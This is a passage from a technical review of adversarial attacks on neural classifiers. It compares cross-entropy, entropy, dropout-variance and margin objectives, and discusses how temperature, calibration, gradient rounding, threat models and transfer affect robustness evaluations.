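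The loss attack also tends to raise entropy on its way to the boundary. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), another paper on language-model training, derives how entropy changes when a small step raises the log-probability of one outcome. Reversing that step gives the effect of raising the loss. With $u_c = p_c(\log p_c + H)$, a small step of size $\eta$ in the logits changes the entropy by about

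$$\eta\Big(u_y - \sum_c p_c\,u_c\Big)$$

The leading class always has the largest $u_c$, so this change in entropy can't be negative while the correct class leads. In the five-class example, the change is $0.065\,\eta$. It would be almost zero if the network were already wrong and the runner-up were the correct class. A rise in entropy during a loss attack is therefore not evidence that the entropy caused the error.

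### What a value of the loss or the entropy proves

An attacker who knows only the final loss can sometimes tell whether the attack succeeded, because a correct prediction has a loss below $\log K$ and a wrong one has a loss of at least $\log 2$. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves both bounds, counting a tie as an error.

With two classes, both bounds on the loss equal 0.69, so the loss alone determines whether the predicted class changes. With more classes, the bounds differ, and a loss between them is not enough to tell. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this range is 0.69 to 6.91.

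A prediction's entropy does not determine whether it is correct, because swapping the probabilities of two classes can turn a correct prediction into an error without changing the entropy. The only exception is the maximum, $\log K$, where all the classes tie and whether the prediction is an error depends on how ties are counted. With ten classes, a prediction with an entropy of 2.2 can be right or wrong, as can one with an entropy of 0.01.

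If the entropy stays below $\log 2$ (about 0.69) everywhere within the budget, no allowed change can turn a correct prediction into an error. If an allowed image did change the predicted class, the line between it and the original image would pass through a tie for first place. At a tie no class has more than half of the probability, so every surprisal is at least $\log 2$, and so is their average, the entropy. An attack can't prove that the entropy stays below this threshold, because it finds only a lower bound on the highest entropy. If it finds a value of $\log 2$ or more, that shows only that the entropy does not rule out an error.

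The loss has a similar weakness for comparing networks. Le and colleagues prove that cross-entropy under attack can rank two classifiers in the wrong order, because a classifier that makes no errors within the budget can have a higher worst-case loss than one that gets nearly everything wrong. The only losses that always give the right order are positive multiples of the error count, plus a constant for each label. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which loss and error count under their attacks gave opposite rankings. Comparisons between networks should therefore count the errors after an attack rather than rely on the average loss or entropy.

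### How raising the loss can miss an error

When the undecided range is wide, a loss-maximising attack can also miss an available error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives an example with two possible predictions. In the first, all the classes are almost equally likely, with the correct class slightly ahead. In the second, two classes share nearly all the probability, with the correct class slightly behind. With ten classes, the correct class might have a probability of 0.11 in the first and 0.49 in the second. The losses are then 2.21 and 0.71, so the attacker chooses the first prediction, which is correct. Maximising entropy leads to the same choice, because the entropies are about 2.30 and 0.69.

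This example doesn't show that a real classifier can offer such a choice within a budget. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), the paper behind that chapter of the thesis, constructs one that does. Its classifier is linear, with two inputs and three classes:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1)$$

The original input is $(0, -1)$, which has logits $(1, 0, 0)$, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. The comparison below shows the point with the highest loss and a point that causes an error.

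| | Highest loss | An available error |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Logits | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Loss | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Entropy | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Prediction | Correct | Wrong |

The loss depends on the combined probability of the two wrong classes. Where the loss is highest, they share that probability equally, so the correct class is still the most probable and more steps would not help the loss-maximising attacker. Moving sideways as well as upwards makes the correct class slightly more probable but gives most of the remaining probability to the third class, which becomes the predicted class. The entropy is also lower at this error than at the point of highest loss.

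### Margin objectives

The remedy is to maximise a quantity whose sign shows whether the prediction is wrong. For each wrong class $j$, define the margin

$$M_j(x) = z_j(x) - z_y(x)$$

The prediction is wrong when the margin $M_j$ of some wrong class $j$ is positive. Robey proves that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed changes is positive, the image that attains it is misclassified, and if it is negative, no allowed change produces an error. Maximising cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because the image with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly.

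Robey's attack, BETA (best targeted attack), maximises each $M_j$ separately and keeps the image with the largest margin. In the linear example, maximising $M_3$ leads to (0.57, 0.57), where the margin is 0.13 and the prediction is wrong. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* reports that, on published CIFAR-10 classifiers, BETA estimated robustness about as well as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and ran about five times as fast.

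Following only the largest margin can also fail, so it matters to climb each margin separately. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, describe a linear classifier with one input and three classes. The margin of one wrong class grows as the input rises, but that class can't become the prediction within the budget. The margin of the other grows as the input falls, and that class can become the prediction. An attacker who follows whichever margin is larger reaches the error from only half of the random starting points. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while trying each wrong class once always succeeds.

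Gowal and colleagues then tested a million random linear classifiers of this size. When an error was possible, two ordinary PGD runs found it 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one of the two wrong classes could win. They proved that one run for each wrong class finds the best attack on any linear classifier if the set of allowed inputs is convex. No such proof exists for deep networks, and they could construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better. On one adversarially trained digit classifier, a carefully tuned ordinary PGD attack reduced accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.36% for trying each class.

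Trying every wrong class also takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes would require 999 separate runs. Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. They also separate the quantity the attacker follows from the rule for keeping an image, so their procedure can save any misclassified image it finds and stop there, whatever the source of the gradient. This would not help the attack in the linear example if it started from the original input, because its path runs straight to the highest loss without passing through a misclassified input.

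*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that a margin loss was the most reliable single choice on average, but cross-entropy did better on some models. Attacks that used cross-entropy for part of a run and a margin-based loss for the rest were stronger than attacks that used either one throughout. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, uses a margin divided by another difference of logits, so that temperature does not affect it. Cross-entropy is still useful, according to the same paper, because raising it lowers the confidence in the correct class. This helps against defences that use random choices, where a barely misclassified input may be classified correctly on the next random draw.

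These findings affect how to interpret the hybrid attack of Tuna and colleagues. If adding a margin objective makes a loss attack stronger, then a gain from adding an uncertainty objective doesn't show that uncertainty caused the gain, because any second direction might have had the same effect. An attack that combines cross-entropy with a margin, using the same step length and compute, would be a useful control.

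### Where disagreement peaks

Entropy measures how evenly the average prediction is spread across classes, and mutual information measures how much the individual predictions disagree. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) notes that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so strong disagreement requires high entropy. But entropy can be high without disagreement. When every dropout run gives two classes 0.5 each, the image is on the decision boundary but the disagreement is zero, so an attacker who raises disagreement would move away from such an image.

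With two classes, high disagreement between runs keeps the attack fairly close to the boundary. If the average probability of one class is $m$, the variance $V$ can't exceed $m(1-m)$, so a variance of 0.20 is possible only if $m$ is between 0.28 and 0.72. The largest possible variance, 0.25, occurs only when half of the runs are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, which is an exact tie. But the attacker may not be able to reach such an image, and the reachable image with the highest variance can be on either side of the boundary.

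In a hypothetical example, two networks classify images along a line, with the original at position $s = 0$. The first network's logit gap in favour of class A is $4 - 20s$, and the second's is $4.5 - 5s$.

| Position $s$ | First network's probability for A | Second network's probability for A | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.055 |
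| 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.196 |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.205 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.167 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.036 |

The average prediction changes from A to B at 0.34, where its entropy also peaks. The variance peaks at 0.40, so an attacker who starts at 0 and raises the variance ends in class B.

An attack that starts at $s = 1$, where the average prediction is B, has the opposite result. Raising the variance in small steps moves the image to the peak at $s = 0.40$, where the prediction is still B, so the attack stops just short of an error. Whether the peak lies beyond the boundary can therefore depend on the class of the starting image. In this example, an attacker who starts at $s = 0$ crosses the boundary before reaching the peak because the network that changes its answer more abruptly also changes it first.

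Tuna and colleagues claim that the variance can peak beyond the boundary, and they illustrate this with simplified drawings of an uncertainty hill. Their evidence is that variant B, which lowers the variance after the first error, succeeds less often. A peak beyond the boundary would explain this, but so could a long step through a curved region, or noise from the fresh dropout draws at every step. Measuring the variance at many points along each attack's path, with the same dropout draws throughout, would show where the peaks are.

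In the hybrid attack, Tuna and colleagues compute the variance gradient with dropout on but take the original label with dropout off, and these two versions of the network can have different decision boundaries. Suppose three dropout runs have logit gaps of 1, 1 and −2.5 in favour of class A. Their probabilities for A are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.08, which average 0.51, so the average prediction is A. But the average logit gap is −0.17, which favours B. If only a linear layer follows the dropout layer, switching dropout off gives the average logits over all possible dropout draws, so a network whose draws behaved like these three would predict B with dropout off.

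Any image between the two boundaries, including one at a variance peak, is misclassified by one version of the network and classified correctly by the other. The digit classifier of Tuna and colleagues has several non-linear layers after dropout, so its logits with dropout off are not exactly the average of its logits with dropout on, and one has to measure the distance between the boundaries.

An attack that raises uncertainty can move inputs away from the training data if the model recognises unfamiliar inputs. Manunza tested deterministic uncertainty estimation, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new input with the training data. In a two-dimensional example, its entropy was high both near the decision boundary and in regions without training data. The entropy attack moved some points into those empty regions instead of towards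 the other class.

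## How the target model's confidence and calibration affect the comparison

Two networks can predict the same class for every possible image and still differ in how easily an attack finds their errors, because one is more confident than the other. Confidence also changes the direction in which each attack moves, so it can determine which attack looks stronger.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a property of one prediction. It is the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts. Calibration, the match between confidence and how often the network is right, is a property of a network on a whole dataset. To measure how far a network falls short of a perfect match, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

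$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $B_m$, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in that bin.

A calibrated network can have very low or very high confidence. The CIFAR-10 test set has equally many images of each class, so a classifier that gave every class a probability of 0.1 on every image would be right 10% of the time at 10% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated and have maximum entropy. A classifier that was right 99.9% of the time at 99.9% confidence would also be calibrated. The gradient that an attack follows at an image depends on the network's logits for that image, not on how often the network is right about other images. Poor calibration therefore matters to an attacker only because it usually comes with abnormally high or low confidence.

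A single calibration error for the whole dataset can also hide large differences between images. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) grouped images by how easily an attack changed their class. Ordinary networks tended to be overconfident on the easily attacked images, while their calibration error on the most robust images was close to zero. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where networks were relatively well calibrated on the least robust images.

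Temperature is a convenient way to study confidence because it changes nothing else about a network. Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy loss on held-out data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Every prediction stays the same, so the same images within the budget are errors at every temperature, and changing the temperature can only affect whether an attack finds them.

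The average prediction of several dropout runs is an exception, because changing the temperature can change the predicted class. In the earlier example, three runs had logit gaps (A minus B) of 1, 1 and −2.5. Their average probability for A is 0.51 at temperature 1 but 0.496 at temperature 10, so the prediction changes from A to B. Anyone who varies the temperature of a dropout classifier should therefore count errors at the original temperature.

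### One prediction at three temperatures

Suppose a network outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for an image, and the first class is correct. Both attacks lower the first logit and raise the other two. The table shows how each attack divides its upward push between the second and third classes, using the logit weights given earlier.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Raising the loss: runner-up / third | Raising the entropy: runner-up / third |
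|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 88% / 12% | 83% / 17% |
| 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 73% / 27% | 63% / 37% |
| 10 | 0.391, 0.320, 0.289 | 52% / 48% | 27% / 73% |

At low temperatures, the two attacks divide their push among the competing classes similarly. At temperature 10, the loss attack still directs about half of its push towards the runner-up class, but the entropy attack directs only about a quarter there.

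The low-temperature limit follows from the gaps between the logits. Let $g$ be the gap between the first and second logits, and $h$ the larger gap between the first and third. When the temperature $T$ is small, the two wrong classes have probabilities of about $e^{-g/T}$ and $e^{-h/T}$. The third class's push, as a fraction of the runner-up's, is then about

$$e^{-(h-g)/T} \;\text{ for the loss}, \qquad \frac{h}{g}\,e^{-(h-g)/T} \;\text{ for the entropy}$$

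Both fractions approach zero as $T$ falls, and in this example they are already below 0.0001 at $T = 0.1$. On a very overconfident network, both attacks therefore act on the top two classes alone. With two classes, they take the same sign steps until the prediction changes, so in exact arithmetic the choice between them would hardly matter.

At high temperatures, the probabilities are all close to $1/C$. If $\bar z$ is the mean of the logits, then $p_k \approx \frac{1}{C}\big(1 + \frac{z_k - \bar z}{T}\big)$, and substituting this into the entropy weights gives

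$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} \approx -\frac{z_k - \bar z}{C\,T^2}$$

Entropy ascent now lowers every logit above the mean and raises every logit below it, which pushes the logits towards equality. The loss attack raises every wrong logit with the same weight, about $1/(CT)$. In the example, the runner-up's share approaches 50% for the loss attack and 20% for the entropy attack. With logits of 4, 3 and 1, the runner-up would be above the mean, so the entropy attack would lower it.

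Temperature can also change which image an attacker chooses. Suppose two images lie within the budget and the first class is correct for both. The network misclassifies image A, which has logits of 2, 2.1 and −4, but correctly classifies image B, which has logits of 1, 0 and 0.

| Temperature | Loss at A (error) | Loss at B (correct) | Entropy at A (error) | Entropy at B (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
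| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

An attacker who keeps the image with the highest value finds the error with both attacks at temperature 0.1, with only the loss attack at temperature 1, and with neither at temperature 10. Someone who compared the attacks only at temperature 1 might conclude that the loss attack is better at finding errors, although the network makes the same errors at all three temperatures.

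An attacker who can read the logits can choose the temperature by running the attack on a copy of the network with rescaled logits, then giving the resulting image to the original network. The temperature is therefore a setting of the attack, like the step length, and a fair comparison tunes it separately for each attack.

The dropout-variance attack works poorly at very low and very high temperatures. At a very low temperature, each dropout run gives every class a probability close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the image hardly affect the variance unless some run is near its own decision boundary. At a very high temperature, every run gives a nearly uniform prediction, and the variance across runs falls roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$.

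### When the gradient rounds to zero

BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient causes problems only through rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens to $p_y$ when the logit gap is a little over 17, and the correct class's weight in the loss gradient, $p_y - 1$, becomes exactly zero. The wrong classes keep their tiny weights until the gap reaches about 100, when their probabilities become too small to store. A pixel doesn't move if its gradient rounds to zero, and may move the wrong way if its gradient is mostly rounding error.

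The entropy gradient does not necessarily vanish sooner than the loss gradient. With two classes it is $zp$ times the loss gradient, so at a logit gap of 17 it is about 17 times as large. The attack can still fail if the code takes the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero. That logarithm is minus infinity, and multiplying it by the zero probability gives an undefined value that spreads through the whole gradient. Computing the log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this.

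On an overconfident network, the uniform-target attack of Ledda and colleagues could cause more errors than a cross-entropy attack simply because only the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Researchers who don't check for zero gradients might mistakenly attribute the extra errors to maximising uncertainty.

A network's confidence can greatly affect a loss-maximising attack. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss against a published CIFAR-10 defence, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better, though it changed none of the network's predictions.

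### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

One remedy is the scaled margin that AutoAttack uses, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the DLR loss is $-2/3$ at every temperature. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 deterministic defended networks, using their adaptive version of PGD. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain margin between logits and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, robust accuracy with the plain margin was up to 21 points higher than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

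Another remedy keeps the cross-entropy loss but rescales the logits at every step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, build on an earlier loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". MIFPE divides the logits by $\Delta$, the gap between the two largest, and treats $\Delta$ as a constant when computing the gradient. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 and logits of 400, 200 and 100 both become 2, 1 and 0.5.

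Their new version, T-MIFPE, multiplies the result by a factor $t$ that it recomputes at every step:

$$L_{\text{T-MIFPE}} = L\Big(\frac{t^{*} z}{\Delta},\, y\Big)$$

While the prediction is still correct, $t^*$ is the value of $t$ that maximises

$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,\big(1 - p_{\pi_1}(t)\big)$$

where $p_{\pi_1}(t)$ is the probability of the top class after rescaling. This expression is the weight on the gradient of the gap between the top two logits, so making it as large as possible makes any rounding error small by comparison. In the example $t^*$ is about 1.23, which amounts to a temperature of about 1.6. The printed solution for $t^*$ contains terms that themselves depend on $t$, so an implementer has to solve it numerically.

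Yu and colleagues tested the network on which cross-entropy had failed in Croce and Hein's experiment. It classified 81.30% of unattacked images correctly, and PGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.12%. MIFPE reduced it to 40.15% and T-MIFPE to 40.12%. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks with the same kind of budget, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than cross-entropy did. The two rescaled losses never differed by more than 0.2 points on these networks, so nearly all the benefit comes from rescaling the logits at all rather than from finding the best factor.

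A loss called Jitter divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by a constant, usually 10. This brings large and small logits into the same range, so it helps with underconfident networks too. Jitter then adds random noise to the resulting probabilities and increases their distance from the correct label, which leads the attack to try a wider range of wrong classes. Jitter changes both the scale of the logits and the search, so a gain from using it doesn't show how much the network's confidence had hindered the original attack. Its scaling also depends on the absolute size of the logits. Logits of 104, 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, but Jitter turns them into 10, 9.8 and 9.7 instead of 10, 5 and 2.5.

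An attacker can also rescale an entropy attack by dividing the logits by $\Delta$ before computing the entropy. Comparing a rescaled loss attack with an unrescaled entropy attack would give the loss attack an unfair advantage on an overconfident network.

### Apparent robustness from temperature alone

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked trained text classifiers after changing only their temperature. The attacks try changes to words or letters and use the classifier's probabilities to choose between them. If every candidate change leaves the confidence at almost exactly 100%, or almost exactly 50% with two classes, the attacker gets little guidance.

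The main results are for DeBERTa, a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy on unattacked reviews was 88.96% at every temperature. The table gives its accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes letters.

| Version of the classifier | Average confidence | Under PWWS | Under DeepWordBug | PWWS after the attacker rescales | DeepWordBug after the attacker rescales |
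|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 20.42% | 20.11% | – | – |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 59.29% | 65.60% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident | 50.00% | 25.17% | 32.18% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

The overconfident version looked about three times as robust as the original, though the two gave identical answers on every possible review. To get around this, the attacker only had to calibrate a copy on held-out reviews, attack the copy and pass the altered reviews to the original classifier. Calibration didn't work on the underconfident version, whose accuracy under PWWS stayed at 27.58%, so the attacker had to search for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy under attack. Raina and colleagues suggest that calibration failed because the right temperature lay in the narrow range between 0 and 1, where their optimiser had trouble finding it.

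Some training methods cause the same problem by accident. A method that rescaled the gradients during adversarial training produced a classifier with 99.97% average confidence. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.07%, but fell to 23.08% after the attacker calibrated a copy of the classifier.

Part of Raina and colleagues' result should also apply to an entropy attack, though they didn't run one. With two classes, loss and entropy rank the candidates in the same order, apart from rounding, until a candidate changes the prediction. An entropy attack would therefore lack guidance in the same way. The result can't show how the two attacks would compare when there are more classes, where temperature changes their directions by different amounts.

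Changing the temperature during training is a different intervention because the network's weights adapt to it. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at temperature 200, and its accuracy under PWWS was 31.49% even after the attacker had calibrated a copy, compared with 21.36% for a network trained at temperature 1. The gain therefore appears to be genuine.

The evidence for image classifiers is weaker. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks at different temperatures and attacked them all at temperature 1. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a network trained at temperature 1 to 0%, but left one trained at temperature 50 at 93.04%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin between logits, their accuracies were 19.19% and 36.13%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD result to the wrong classes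 all being about equally far away in the high-temperature network, so the gradient has no clear direction.

A simpler explanation is that the PGD gradients had vanished. Training at temperature 50 tends to produce logits about 50 times as large, which make the network extremely overconfident at temperature 1. Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at temperature 1 avoids weakened gradients, but for these networks it probably weakens them. The large difference between the two attacks fits this explanation. Rerunning PGD after dividing the logits by 50 would test it.

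### Why adversarial training tends to make models underconfident

Adversarially trained networks usually have the opposite problem. Ledda and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the case of two classes, A and B. Let $q$ be the true probability that an image belongs to A, and $\alpha$ the probability that the network gives A. Ordinary training on unlimited data minimises

$$-q\log\alpha - (1-q)\log(1-\alpha)$$

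which is lowest when $\alpha = q$. The network then states the true probability.

Adversarial training adds an attacker who can lower the probability of the correct class by $\beta$, whichever class that is. The average loss becomes

$$-q\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-q)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-q}{1-\alpha-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = q - \beta(2q-1)$$

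A rearrangement makes the effect easier to see:

$$\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\big(q - \tfrac12\big)$$

The network moves its prediction towards one half by a fixed proportion. If $q = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it gives class A a probability of 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Even if the image certainly belongs to A, the network gives A a probability of only 0.8. High confidence in A would lower the loss on images labelled A, but it would either raise the loss too much on those labelled B or leave the network too vulnerable when the attacker moves the prediction.

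The figure of 0.8 for an unambiguous image also shows a weakness in treating $\beta$ as fixed. If the attacker can always take 0.2 from either class, each class must start with a probability of at least 0.2, so no prediction can be more confident than 0.8. In a real network, how far the attacker can move a probability depends on the weights, and this distance shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain.

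According to the resulting theorem, an adversarially trained classifier has at least as much entropy on every training image as an ordinarily trained one. Besides a fixed $\beta$, the theorem assumes two classes, unlimited data (so that no epistemic uncertainty remains), training that has reached equilibrium, and an attacker equally strong against both classes. The theorem is stated for any $\beta \ge 0$, but the derivation needs $\beta$ below one half, because otherwise the loss contains logarithms of negative numbers. Ledda and colleagues describe their theory as a compass for further research, not a final account.

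### The test on 23 adversarially trained models

Ledda and colleagues then tested 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models, on 8,000 images from each dataset. They used a signed calibration error, which is positive when a model is underconfident. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the text and plots both use this meaning.) Before any attack, the error was positive for 21 of the 23 models, with values up to 0.39, and −0.01 for the other two. This fits the theorem's prediction, although they did not test ordinarily trained versions of the same networks for comparison. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) made that comparison for 71 adversarially trained models and found them less confident than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

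To measure how far an attacker can move a model's uncertainty, Ledda and colleagues subtracted the lowest entropy they could reach within the budget from the highest. They call the difference the uncertainty span.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible span | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| Smallest average span of any model | 0.335 | 1.348 |
| Largest average span of any model | 0.920 | 2.272 |

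The CIFAR-10 column leaves out a model with a span of 0.149 because its design hides gradients and Ledda and colleagues consider its result unreliable. They report a slight correlation between a narrow span and robust accuracy. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.44. The model with the narrowest span had a robust accuracy of 52.48%, the third lowest of the 14, and was the most underconfident of all 23 models.

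That model's span may be narrow partly because its confidence is low, since temperature also changes the span. Suppose an attack moves an image's logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 2 and 1. The image reaches the decision boundary at any temperature, but its entropy rises by 0.49 at temperature 1 and by only 0.007 at temperature 10. Calibrating every model before measuring its span would make the ranking more informative.

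### Varying calibration alone

No published study appears to vary calibration alone while comparing the two attacks. Raina and colleagues varied only the temperature, but ran no uncertainty attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests both PGD and an entropy attack against several defences, and suggests that the entropy attack exploited weaknesses in an adversarially trained model's calibration. But adversarial training changes a network's weights and decision boundaries as well as its confidence, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration.

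The missing experiment needs only one trained network with three or more classes. A researcher would divide its logits by several temperatures, including the one that calibrates it, and run both attacks at each temperature with the same starting points, steps and budget. They would then count the errors on the original network. If the entropy attack caused fewer errors than the loss attack only at high temperatures, low confidence would explain its weakness on that network. If it caused fewer errors at every temperature, something else would have to explain the gap, such as how the pixels affect the different logits.

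## Deciding what the attacker knows and wants

The result of a comparison also depends on what the attacker can see and wants to achieve. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Anyone comparing loss-maximising and uncertainty-maximising attacks has to settle whether the attacker can read the network's weights, whether they know the correct label and the system's measure of uncertainty, and whether the system predicts with one network or averages several.

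### What the attacker can see

The gradient formulas so far assume a white-box attacker, who can read the weights. A black-box attacker can only send in images and read the outputs. If the system returns every class's probability, they can compute both the loss and the entropy and increase either one by trial and error. They can compute neither if it returns only the predicted class.

Many systems return only the predicted class and its confidence. Suppose a ten-class system reports 60% confidence. The loss on the predicted class is 0.51, but the entropy could be anything from 0.67, if one other class has the remaining 40%, to 1.55, if the other nine share it equally. A comparison in this setting favours the loss attack, because the attacker can calculate the loss exactly but can only bound the entropy.

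An attacker who only wants to raise uncertainty doesn't need the correct label. They need it if they want the system to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, because they have to raise confidence on the images it misclassifies and lower it on the rest.

Knowing exactly how the system measures uncertainty may matter less. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that decides which images to refuse. On CIFAR-10, one version of SelectiveNet misclassified 0.67% of the images it accepted. Attacking the extra output raised this to 7.72%, while attacking the ordinary softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%. An attacker who didn't know about the extra output would have done no worse at this attack budget.

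### Following the predictor in use

A system may predict with one network, the average of many dropout runs, or the average of an ensemble. The attacker should normally take the gradient through whichever the system uses, because an image that fools one network may not fool the average.

For an average, the order of operations matters. The loss of the average prediction is $-\log \bar p_y$, which differs from the average of the separate losses. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for the $T$ runs:

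$$\nabla_x(-\log \bar p_y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\nabla_x\big(-\log p_y^{(t)}\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{p_y^{(t)}}{\sum_{s} p_y^{(s)}}$$

Compared with averaging the losses, taking the loss of the average prediction gives more weight to runs that still give the correct class a high probability. Suppose there are two classes, and two runs give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the average prediction is still correct. An attacker who averages the losses pushes eight times as hard on the logit gap of the second run, which is already wrong, as on that of the first. An attacker who uses the loss of the average pushes less than twice as hard on the second run as on the first. Dia and colleagues average the losses when they attack classifiers with random weights. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* uses the logarithm of the average prediction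 in one of its attacks.

With an ensemble, the attacker can compute the gradient exactly by including every member. With dropout, the attacker can only estimate it from a set of runs, and if a small estimation error flips the gradient's sign for a pixel, a sign step moves that pixel the full distance in the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation five times its mean. A single run then gives the wrong sign 42% of the time, and an average of 30 runs does so 14% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* uses 30 runs for each attack step and a separate sample of 100 to measure the result.

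Some evidence goes against always attacking the predictor in use. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked classifiers that measured confidence by the entropy of a dropout average. Attacking this entropy directly did slightly more damage with very small budgets, but attacking the softmax confidence of the network with dropout off did much more damage with larger ones. The two attacks differed in both predictor and objective, and each computed only one gradient, so it's unclear which difference mattered. A careful evaluator could run each attack through both the dropout average and the network with dropout off, and keep the more damaging result.

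The comparison is unfair if only one attacker targets the predictor being evaluated. For example, the loss attacker might use the network with dropout off and the uncertainty attacker 50 dropout runs, while the evaluator counts errors on the dropout average. The uncertainty attack may then cause more errors because it targeted the right predictor. If the system instead makes each prediction from a single random run, it may classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the evaluator should average the error count over repeated predictions.

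### Transfer to unseen models

An attacker without access to the weights can attack a substitute network and hope the resulting images also fool the target. No published study appears to test how well loss-maximising and uncertainty-maximising attacks transfer under the same conditions. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* leaves transfer to future work.

The choice of substitute can greatly affect how well a loss attack works. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by reinforcement learning. The classifier's accuracy was 48.84% on images made using the classifier itself, but 8.29% on images made using an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, so its own gradients were a poor guide to its errors. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained substitutes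 produced images that transferred better, both within and between two families of network. A comparison of loss and uncertainty attacks should therefore use the same substitute for both.

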